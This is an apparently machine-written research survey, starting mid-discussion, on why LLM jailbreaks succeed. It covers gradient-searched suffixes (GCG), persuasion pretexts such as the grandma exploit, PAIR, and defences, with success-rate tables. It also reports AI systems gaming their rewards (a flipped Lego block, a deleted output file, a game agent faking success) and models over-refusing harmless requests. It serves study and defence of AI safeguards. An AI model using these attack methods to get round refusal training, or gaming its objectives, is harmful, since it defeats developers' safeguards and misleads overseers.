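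A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to forget one of these conditions. They add that a more powerful learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so mistakes in the target matter more as AI improves.

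### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In each, somebody cares about a goal *G* but has to use a measurable proxy *M*.

Regressional failure happens because the proxy contains noise:

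*M* = *G* + noise

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and luck, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If an option scores four points above average, two of those points will typically come from quality and two from luck. Choosing the highest score on any imperfect proxy selects partly for luck.

Extremal failure happens when a search reaches cases unlike those in which people checked the proxy, just as the relationship between height and wind speed near the ground doesn't hold at high altitude. Causal failure happens when somebody changes the proxy directly, as when a teacher raises everyone's grades without teaching them anything. Adversarial failure happens when another person or system with different goals exploits the proxy, perhaps by causing one of the other failures on purpose.

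Both kinds of jailbreak are adversarial in this sense. Developers want a model that never gives a harmful answer, and their proxy for this is that it refuses harmful requests like those used in training and testing. An adversarial suffix exploits the proxy by extremal failure, since it takes the model far from any text that refusal training covered. A pretext is more like changing the grades, because it makes the request look harmless without making the answer less dangerous. Manheim and Garrabrant weren't writing about chatbots, so this classification is only a rough fit.

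*Embedded Agency* (2019) helps explain why the suffix was easier to predict than persuasion jailbreaks. It describes extremal failure as the result of "optimizing too hard", which takes a system away from typical cases and into unfamiliar ones. Anyone who had applied this to chatbots would have worried about strange inputs, but a persuasion jailbreak can be a very ordinary input, such as a bedtime story.

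### Who is searching

In most of these examples the AI searches for a way around its designers' target. In a jailbreak, a user or a user's program searches for a way around the AI's training:

| Case | What does the searching | What it searches for | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot | The learning algorithm | A high bottom face on the red block | A reward meant to require stacking |
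| Bostrom's smiling people | The AI | Smiles | A goal meant to require happiness |
| GCG | The attacker's program | A suffix that makes "Sure, here is" likely | Refusal training |
| Grandma exploit | Users | A story that gets an answer | Refusal training |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in October 2022, describes adversarial failure as a model manipulating the proxy used to train it, and says the models in its experiments were too weak to do that. ChatGPT came out the following month, and users soon began manipulating it.

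Refusal training does involve the kind of search that the older writing described, in this case for weights that score well. The shallow refusal that Qi and colleagues found is an unintended solution, somewhat like the upside-down block, and the attacker benefits from it.

In 2002, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began the AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade another person to let it out. Some people did. The lesson was that a clever machine might persuade its guards. The grandma exploit reversed the roles, with a person persuading a machine that was acting as the guard.

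### Hard searches and easy ones

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) is a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a security expert describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them, or one in 10^2300, make the program misbehave, a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one. The expert says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part".

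GCG fits this description closely. Its search often finds a working suffix for Vicuna in a few hundred steps, while ordinary users could have typed prompts for years without finding one.

The grandma exploit doesn't fit this prediction. The film-script and cartoon versions needed only small revisions, and one of the supposedly neutral messages in the 2025 pilot by Meincke and colleagues almost always got an answer about a drug. These inputs weren't rare, so finding them took hardly any optimization. A safeguard that fails after two or three tries is weak, and predicting its failure doesn't require a theory of strong optimizers.

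One possible reply is that strong optimization didn't produce all of the older cases either. Turning over a Lego block, for example, is easier than stacking it. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists two more cases from Krakovna's collection that must have been just as easy once a system happened to find them. One program had to sort a list and returned an empty one, which counted as sorted. Another deleted the file that contained the correct output. A weak search will find a loophole if the loophole is easier to reach than the intended solution.

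Another reply is that the users were collectively a strong optimizer. In April, Fortune (2023) reported on Jailbreak Chat, a website started a few months earlier by a hobbyist named Albert, who also had a newsletter with several thousand followers. Visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked, which amounted to a search with posts as candidates and votes as scores.

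Sharing can make a large difference. Suppose one idea in 10,000 works and each try is independent. Someone who tries 20 ideas has a 0.2% chance of finding a jailbreak. If 5,000 people try 20 each, they make 100,000 tries and should find about ten jailbreaks, which everyone can then copy.

This probably explains why the most widely copied prompts were so effective, since ineffective ones would have attracted few votes. It doesn't explain why so many people succeeded alone. The hackers in the Cisco Talos logs often just claimed to have permission. Refusal training in those models was weak against this lie, which is the first one many people would think of.

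### Patches and what lies next to them

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped create, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness and whose programmers fix its faults one at a time. When the AI becomes clever enough to plan to give people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize all the drugs on the prohibited list, and it starts to design a new drug. After a few more rounds, it is planning an advertising campaign for heroin.

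Suppose an AI scores heroin at 100, cocaine at 99 and telling jokes at 20. If the programmers penalize heroin by 100, its score falls to zero, but cocaine becomes the best plan. To get the jokes they wanted, they would have to penalize every plan that scores above 20, including plans they haven't imagined.

Arbital gives three conditions for this to happen. Something must be searching for options that meet a certain standard. The options must be too varied to list in full, unlike in noughts and crosses, where a programmer can forbid the centre square and check every alternative. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Jailbreaks meet all three conditions, with the user doing the searching. A developer who blocks prompts about a dead grandmother still has to deal with prompts that use a dead grandfather, a film script or a cartoon instead.

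*Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, a July 2023 post on Schneier on Security, said that OpenAI could patch the published example suffix but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". In Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, Shawn Shan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that developers also can't predict how attackers will respond to a patch.

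In a comment below the Arbital article, a reader, Paul, objected that reasonable people wouldn't build an AI that maximizes something and then add penalties whenever it misbehaves, because that approach looks hopeless from the start. Refusal training is more sensible than a list of forbidden topics, since the model learns a general category from examples. But the article also predicted that a set of examples labelled as unwanted would probably fail to cover every kind of unwanted behaviour, which is a good description of what happened with refusal training.

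The prediction is less accurate if it means that defences never improve. By 2025, suffixes from a small open model almost never worked on the leading commercial models. Better training can block a whole class of attacks at once, although Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and found that attackers who adapted to the defence still beat most of them.

The alternative in Yudkowsky's dialogue is to remove an assumption instead of adding another barrier. A beginner suggests encrypting the file that holds a computer's passwords and hiding the key. The expert would store only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a guess but can't turn back into the password. An attacker then can't trick the computer into revealing the passwords, because it doesn't have them. A refusal-trained chatbot is like the beginner's design, because it still contains whatever it has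 learned to withhold. The equivalent of the expert's design would be a model that had never learned the dangerous information.

### The searcher and the permitted text

Gibberish may seem typical of machines and stories typical of people. But the form of an attack also depends on what text the searcher is free to use:

| Searcher | Any string of characters | Readable language |
|---|---|---|
| People | Spammers misspelling words to get past a filter | The grandma exploit |
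| A program | GCG | PAIR |

PAIR uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the target model's answers. Like GCG, it searches automatically, but every prompt it tries is a sentence.

Searches of this sort tend to find the tricks people use, such as the spy story and the office notes in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. So optimization alone doesn't lead to gibberish. GCG produces gibberish because it can use any token and its score doesn't measure whether the result makes sense.

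These examples have a weakness as evidence, because the program that writes the attacks is a language model that learned from human writing and might produce pretexts even without much of a search. Researchers sometimes also give it a head start. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes an earlier program that improves jailbreaks written by people, and Zeng and colleagues told their program which persuasion technique to use.

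A cleaner test is to keep GCG's way of searching and restrict its text. Boreiko and colleagues did this with their count of how often one token follows another. They set a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass and allowed GCG to make only those swaps that stayed within it. They adapted several other attacks in similar ways and ran them all on ten open models. These are the average success rates:

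| Attack | No limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions plus a searched suffix | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (recombines fragments of sentences) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

GCG lost only four points, so its success doesn't depend much on very rare combinations of tokens. Boreiko and colleagues think earlier tests, in which GCG had trouble finding fluent suffixes, gave defenders a false sense of security because the attacks were too weak.

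The limit is loose, however, and unreadable text can pass it. Each word in "of the end to be a way in the" often follows the one before it, but the phrase means nothing. The experiment therefore shows that a token search can succeed without the strangest strings, but not that it would find something like the grandmother prompt. Rare pairs of tokens also seem to help a little. Boreiko and colleagues found that the effective attacks often used pairs that never occur in ordinary text, or occur mainly in places like Reddit posts and computer code.

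In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG did better than PAIR on average, the reverse of what Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues had found. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded 36% of the time and PAIR 4%. Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG directly on each model and gave every model a protective system prompt, which may have hurt PAIR. The two studies also used different judges. Which attack looks stronger apparently depends on the test conditions.

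The attack in the first row of the table, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, belongs in both columns of the earlier table. A person writes instructions in plain language, and a program then searches for a suffix to add to them by changing tokens at random, without using gradients. On Llama 2 7B, the instructions alone never succeeded, and adding the suffix raised the success rate to 50%.

### The attacker's imperfect target

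An attacker's program can also meet its objective without getting a harmful answer. GCG's loss depends only on how likely the model is to begin with a target phrase such as "Sure, here is", so the loss could be perfect even if the model then refused.

A suffix can also have a low loss and fail at the first word. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports this for Llama 2 7B. The loss covers every token in the target, so very good results on the later ones can hide a bad result on the first. Suppose the target has ten tokens. With suffix A, the first has a probability of 1% and each of the others 99%. With suffix B, every token has a probability of 60%. The losses are

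A: −log(0.01) − 9 × log(0.99) = 4.7

B: −10 × log(0.6) = 5.1

GCG would keep A because its loss is lower. But the model starts with "Sure" only 1% of the time with A, compared with 60% with B. With A, it probably starts with an apology instead. In general, suffixes with lower losses succeeded more often, but the experiment also found many successful suffixes with higher losses.

*AdvPrefix* (2024) describes failures in which a model agrees to a request and then gives an incomplete or irrelevant answer. The researchers also tested longer suffixes, which give the search more freedom to reduce the loss. With GCG's usual target, longer suffixes raised the success rate on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 but lowered it on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where more answers were incomplete or irrelevant. The drop on those two models is an example of Goodhart's law, because the target was an imperfect proxy for the attacker's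 real goal. Longer suffixes helped when the researchers used a target that matched that goal better.

Attacks that use a judge have a similar problem, because a program that keeps trying until the judge approves will sometimes stop at a failure the judge approved by mistake. Suppose 5% of tries succeed, and the judge approves all of those plus 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 tries, it approves 50 successes and about 48 failures, so almost half of the apparent jailbreaks are failures. This is regressional failure, with the judge's errors as the noise. Real judges can make more errors than this. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly approved around 20% of the answers from one Claude model, compared with under 5% for the other models.

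A bad proxy hurts an attacker less than it hurts a developer. An attacker who wants one harmful answer can read the result, discard failures and try again, while a developer would have to check the model's answers to every prompt anyone might send.

### What people have said since 2022

Users jailbroke ChatGPT within a day of its release, and people who followed AI risk disagreed about what this proved. Some thought that OpenAI had taken serious precautions and that internet users had collectively outwitted it, much as the older argument would suggest. Others replied that OpenAI must have known that jailbreaks were possible and had released the chatbot anyway. The second view has some support, because a company could discover role-play jailbreaks through its own testing. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had already found, in informal tests, that their model would produce harmful text if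 somebody asked it to play a malevolent character.

Later papers made the link to the older argument explicit, as *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) does in its title. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI will inevitably leave something important out of the target, and that further optimization can then sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the score. Since nobody can predict when this will start, the paper calls for a limit on how hard developers optimize. Such a limit might improve refusal training, but it wouldn't restrict attackers, who can search for as long as they like.

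In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues, including Krakovna, collected 26 cases of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked with them. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. They conclude that today's large models haven't solved the problem of flawed targets and can make it worse.

Jailbreaks are weaker evidence for Bostrom's main worry, which was about an AI pursuing its own goal against its makers' wishes. A jailbroken chatbot doesn't need such a goal, because it fails by doing what the wrong person asks. Someone could accept that every refusal-trained model has loopholes and still doubt that an AI would ever look for loopholes itself. Cases like those of Dharna and colleagues bear on that doubt more directly, because there the AI does the searching.

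## Explanations of why both kinds of attack work

Earlier research gave some reason to expect each kind of jailbreak, but it doesn't explain why the same model is vulnerable to both. Researchers have proposed four main accounts. Refusal training may conflict with helpfulness and cover too few kinds of input. Models may have picked up human weaknesses from human text. A suffix may be a form of persuasion, or some other meaningful signal, that only the model can read. Training may have made harmful answers rare without removing them, so some prompt can always elicit them. More than one of these accounts could be true. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the first account "a prominent hypothesis", but adds that researchers still don't understand well why safeguards fail.

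### Conflicting goals and gaps in refusal training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways refusal training fails. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusal conflict with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model understands a kind of input that its refusal training didn't cover.

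To demonstrate competing objectives, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Training discourages models from refusing harmless instructions, so GPT-4 tends to write the phrase, and a refusal is then unlikely. This produced harmful answers to 22% of 32 requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was "Hello!". Rules against the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, while rules with the opposite meaning never worked. The effect therefore depended on what the instructions said, not only on the presence of extra text.

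One test of mismatched generalization used requests written in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 from its general training, but its refusal training probably contained no such requests. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 34% of the time and Claude 1.3 did so 38%. Combining several techniques raised the rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude 1.3.

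"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) describes two failures that can explain both kinds of jailbreak. Training to be helpful can conflict with training to refuse, and refusal training may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text. A pretext exploits the first failure by giving the model a reason to help that competes with its reason to refuse. GCG, which uses gradients to find suffixes, exploits both, because it optimizes for an agreeable opening to the model's reply and its gibberish is unlike the text in refusal training. The paper didn't test these suffixes.

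But a successful suffix must be doing something more specific than adding unfamiliar text. When Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B a random suffix, its refusal signal stayed strong, even though refusal training presumably covers random gibberish no better than the gibberish GCG produces. A suffix also leaves the request in plain English, unlike Base64, which hides it from anyone who can't decode it.

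The account is also so flexible that almost any jailbreak can count as a conflict or a gap once someone has found it. Its most useful prediction is that closing one gap will leave others open. Claude 1.3 fits this prediction well. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless request presented as role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

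Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report newer but weaker support. They combined three known techniques, one of them an expert persona, against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with all three. They wrote 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but these rates match one category in seven and five in seven, so the rise seems to come from just four more categories. They argue that the combination overloads the model's safety reasoning, but they didn't measure this.

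### Susceptibility learned from people

If models learn from human text when people tend to give in, methods that persuade people should also work on models. Meincke and colleagues gave this "parahuman" explanation for their results. Zeng and colleagues suggest something similar, and point out that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. The count is weak evidence, because a page can mention persuasion without showing anyone being persuaded, and people often give in without anyone using the word.

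Claude 1 and Claude 2 are hard to explain on this account. They had presumably also learned from a huge amount of human writing, but none of Zeng and colleagues' persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) worked on them. Zeng and colleagues suggest the reason may be Anthropic's use of AI feedback, in which a model helps to judge answers during training. If so, human text explains only where the weakness came from, and later training can remove much of it.

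A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but with exchanges in which people persuade each other removed for one of them. Zeng and colleagues considered removing such text as a defence, but thought it might make models less useful because persuasion is common in ordinary communication.

The idea that models copy a human weakness doesn't explain why suffixes work, because people don't give in to gibberish, so human writing has no such habit to copy. Web text contains broken code and other junk, some of which may happen to come before helpful answers, but a model that learned this pattern wouldn't be copying a human weakness.

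### The suffix as a message or a feature

GCG looks for strings that make a model answer "Sure", so Zeng and colleagues suggest that its gibberish suffixes "may be seen as persuasive messages understandable to LLMs". Their main evidence is that telling GPT-3.5 it was not easily persuaded stopped all GCG attacks and most PAPs.

The same instruction can stop both kinds of attack even if they work for different reasons. It could have made GPT-3.5 more cautious about harmful requests in general. The suffixes came from open models, so they may have barely worked on GPT-3.5, and a little extra caution would then be enough to stop them. If suffixes work by persuasion, this instruction should stop more of them than one that urges caution without mentioning persuasion.

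Suffixes also don't behave much like messages. A few typing errors usually ruin a suffix, while an emotional plea with the same errors still makes sense. Some suffixes contain fragments of readable instructions, such as an order to begin with "Sure". But such an order gives the model no reason to think that the request is acceptable, so it isn't persuasion in the ordinary sense.

A more modest claim is that a suffix activates a real feature, meaning some pattern that the model learned in training and normally uses. Ilyas and colleagues had argued this about altered images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tested it by building suffixes from entirely harmless material. They took 1,000 ordinary requests and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers as poems or as point-by-point lists. For each style, they searched for one suffix that would make a model answer any request that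 way. They then added the suffixes to 500 other harmless requests and to 520 harmful ones:

| Style of the harmless answers | Llama 2: answers in that style | Llama 2: harmful answers | Mistral: answers in that style | Mistral: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Point-by-point list | 86.8% | 67.8% | 88.6% | 88.3% |

The list suffix often broke Llama 2's refusals even though the search that found it had never used a harmful request. This is good evidence that a suffix can work by activating an ordinary feature. But the poem suffix changed the style of Llama 2's answers just as reliably and never produced a harmful one, so a strong feature isn't always enough to break a refusal. Perhaps starting a list commits the model to answering in a way that starting a poem doesn't.

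The researchers also did the reverse, adding suffixes built from harmful answers to harmless requests to see whether the resulting answers had anything in common. Some suffixes consistently produced a style, such as text that resembled basic programming. Others had no visible effect on style, which might mean that they contain no feature or that they contain one people can't recognize. The researchers picked out the clear cases by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

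*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a less selective measure. It used a tool that splits a model's activations into many separate features, and compared the features that different suffixes activated most strongly. Overlap was the number of features that both texts activated divided by the number that either activated. It averaged 0.36 between suffixes built on different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text. If each text activated 50 features, two suffixes would share about 26 of them, and a suffix and a random text would share about eight. The suffixes clearly have something in common, but part of the overlap could come from GCG favouring certain odd tokens.

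If suffixes activate general features, they should work on requests they weren't built for. Most of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues built on Gemma 2 worked on other requests at least occasionally. But Arditi and colleagues built 100 suffixes on Qwen 1.8B and found only one that worked well on a wide range of requests. In *AnchorRep*, suffixes built for single requests often worked on other requests on Mistral 7B, but did so less than 1% of the time on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B. The paper concludes that broad suffixes result from insufficient safety training. That explanation fits Llama 3 better than Vicuna, which was easily jailbroken by a shared suffix in the original GCG experiments.

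### Harmful behaviour that is rare but still there

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, no training that merely makes bad behaviour rarer can be safe against every prompt. They treat the model's output as a mixture:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before anybody enters a prompt. P₋ might be what the model learned from the worst of its training text. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that:

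- α is greater than zero, though it can be tiny.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- P₋ and P₊ stay distinguishable. In text written by P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average, on a log scale, however long the text becomes.

It follows that for any small number ε, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences needed is at most about

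(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

The proof lets P₋ write the prompt. Each sentence is then further evidence that the text comes from P₋, so the model gives more weight to P₋ when it predicts what comes next. Evidence of this kind adds up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds after *n* steps = log-odds at the start + *n* × evidence per step

Suppose the odds of harmful behaviour start at one in a million, which is −13.8 in log-odds, and each token of the prompt adds 0.5. Even odds are zero in log-odds, so the prompt needs 13.8/0.5 = 27.6 tokens, or 28 in practice:

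| Tokens in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 20 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 40 | 6.2 | 99.8% |

If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only 14 more tokens. This is the most worrying part of the result, because a developer could make the behaviour much rarer on ordinary requests while making attacks only slightly harder.

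Wolf and colleagues tried the method on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract a real P₋ from a model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its writing as prompts. The chat model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, roughly as predicted from their estimates of α and β. But disagreeableness is an attitude, so the experiment doesn't show that dangerous information is equally easy to bring out.

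They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the base model. They therefore conjectured that training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

The theorem also covers conversations. If the model replies well, its replies count as evidence for P₊, and the attacker needs more text to overcome them. This might help explain why gradual commitment works so well, since an attacker who starts with acceptable requests keeps refusals out of the conversation.

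It is easy to accept that α is above zero, because language models give nearly every text some probability. The other assumptions are more doubtful. If training taught even P₋, the worst-behaved part of the model, to recover after certain prompts, it would no longer always behave badly, and the proof wouldn't apply. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so it doesn't rule out an effective filter on the answers. A limit on prompt length could also, in principle, keep a well-trained model safe.

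Even if every assumption holds, the theorem can't explain why *both* kinds of jailbreak work. It depends only on how much evidence a prompt provides for P₋, so a sentence about a grandmother and a row of junk tokens count the same if they shift the odds equally. The theorem guarantees that at least one prompt will work, which would be true even if every successful prompt were gibberish, or every one a story. The prompt in the proof consists of whatever P₋ would write, so it is neither.

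*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) offers a newer theory that is also meant to cover both suffixes and rewritten prompts. It studies small changes to a request's embeddings that move a model from refusing towards answering while the model still interprets the request as harmful. The paper shows that removing all such changes puts demands on the same parts of the model that it needs for ordinary answers, so making the model safer may make it less useful. The theory doesn't fit pretexts that lead the model to interpret a harmful request as harmless.

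### Results that would separate the accounts

The accounts lead to different expectations about larger models, about training against one kind of attack, and about what happens inside the model:

| Account | Larger models | Training against persuasion only | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goals and gaps in training | New abilities bring new weaknesses | Little protection against suffixes | Attacks can differ |
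| Susceptibility learned from people | Persuasion still works | No prediction for suffixes | Persuasion prompts resemble persuasion between people |
| Suffix as persuasion | Both attacks change together | Protection against suffixes too | Suffixes and persuasion activate the same features |
| Suffix as another kind of feature | Depends on the feature | Little protection against suffixes | Suffixes share features that persuasion lacks |
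| Rare behaviour that remains | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The evidence on model size is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that the best role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% to GPT-4, while the Base64 attack worked on 3% and 34%. GPT-3.5 usually couldn't understand the encoded text. The Base64 result fits their argument that new abilities create new weaknesses. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. However, the two models differed in training as well as size.

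Comparisons within a model family avoid some of that problem. *MixAT* (2025) reports that PAPs succeeded on 57.5% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B and 60% to the 32B version, while GCG succeeded on 70% for both. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, GCG fell from 59.5% on Gemma 2 2B to 40% on the 9B version, and PAPs fell from 5.2% to 2.9%. The success rates of the two attacks moved roughly together in both families, as the persuasion account of suffixes would predict. But they would also do so if the models simply differed in how strongly they refuse in general. PAIR, which also writes plain language, stayed at about 31% on both Gemma models.

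Cross-protection is a sharper test. If a suffix is persuasion in another form, a model that has learned to resist persuasion should also resist suffixes. *MixAT* trained four models to refuse PAPs based on all 40 persuasion techniques, and also tested a model that other researchers had trained only against GCG suffixes. These are the success rates before and after training:

| Model | Trained against | PAP before | PAP after | GCG before | GCG after |
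|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Persuasion | 87.5% | 2.5% | 85% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | Persuasion | 45% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Persuasion | 57.5% | 10% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Persuasion | 60% | 35% | 70% | 80% |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG suffixes | 87.5% | 65% | 85% | 0% |

Each rate comes from only 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points. Even so, training against persuasion gave three of the four models no clear protection against suffixes. The exception, Zephyr, had answered 85% of the plain harmful requests before training, so almost any refusal training would have helped it. These results are the best evidence so far against the idea that suffixes are a form of persuasion. They fit the view that refusal training protects mainly against the kinds of input it includes.

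Training against suffixes gave some protection against PAPs, but the trained model also refused about two thirds of a set of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, so general overcaution could explain the improvement. *HarmBench*, which introduced this training method, reports that it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR. In *MixAT*'s tests, however, PAIR's success rate fell from 97.5% to 7.5%.

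Another method trains on small changes to the embeddings instead of real text. In *MixAT*, it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAP's only from 45% to 30%. When training combined these changes with PAPs, PAPs failed completely on all four models, and GCG's rate fell to between 5% and 22.5%. The training again increased refusals of harmless requests, and Llama 3 answered 40% of the ones that sounded dangerous, down from 98%.

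A defense can protect against both attacks without training on either. *Fail-Closed Alignment* describes a method that finds a model's refusal direction, removes it, trains the model to refuse without it, and repeats the process, so the model ends up with several ways to refuse. On Qwen2.5 14B, GCG's success rate fell from 46% to 2%, PAIR's from 27% to 1%, and PAP's from 7.5% to 0.3%. This suggests that the attacks share a late step, weakening refusal, even if they reach it in different ways.

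A simpler method in the same experiments, which teaches models to refuse after a harmful opening, had uneven results. On Llama 2 7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 3.5% but PAIR's only from 11% to 9%. On Qwen2.5 14B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 27% to 10% but GCG's only from 46% to 43%. Results on one model may therefore be a poor guide to results on another.

Measurements inside the models also suggest that the two kinds of attack work differently. After the repeated training, Llama 3 8B had five refusal directions that were active on harmful requests. GCG weakened all five by 10–15%, while PAIR weakened two by more than half and the other three by 25–45%. But these attacks rarely succeeded on that model, so the figures may not reflect how successful attacks work.

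Researchers could extend the comparison of features in suffixes to include persuasion. They could record which features activate when a model reads one person persuading another, then check for those features in successful PAPs and successful GCG suffixes for the same requests. If the suffixes activated them more than random gibberish did, that would be the first direct support for Zeng and colleagues' suggestion. If the suffixes shared features only with one another, they would be meaningful to the model but would not be persuasion.
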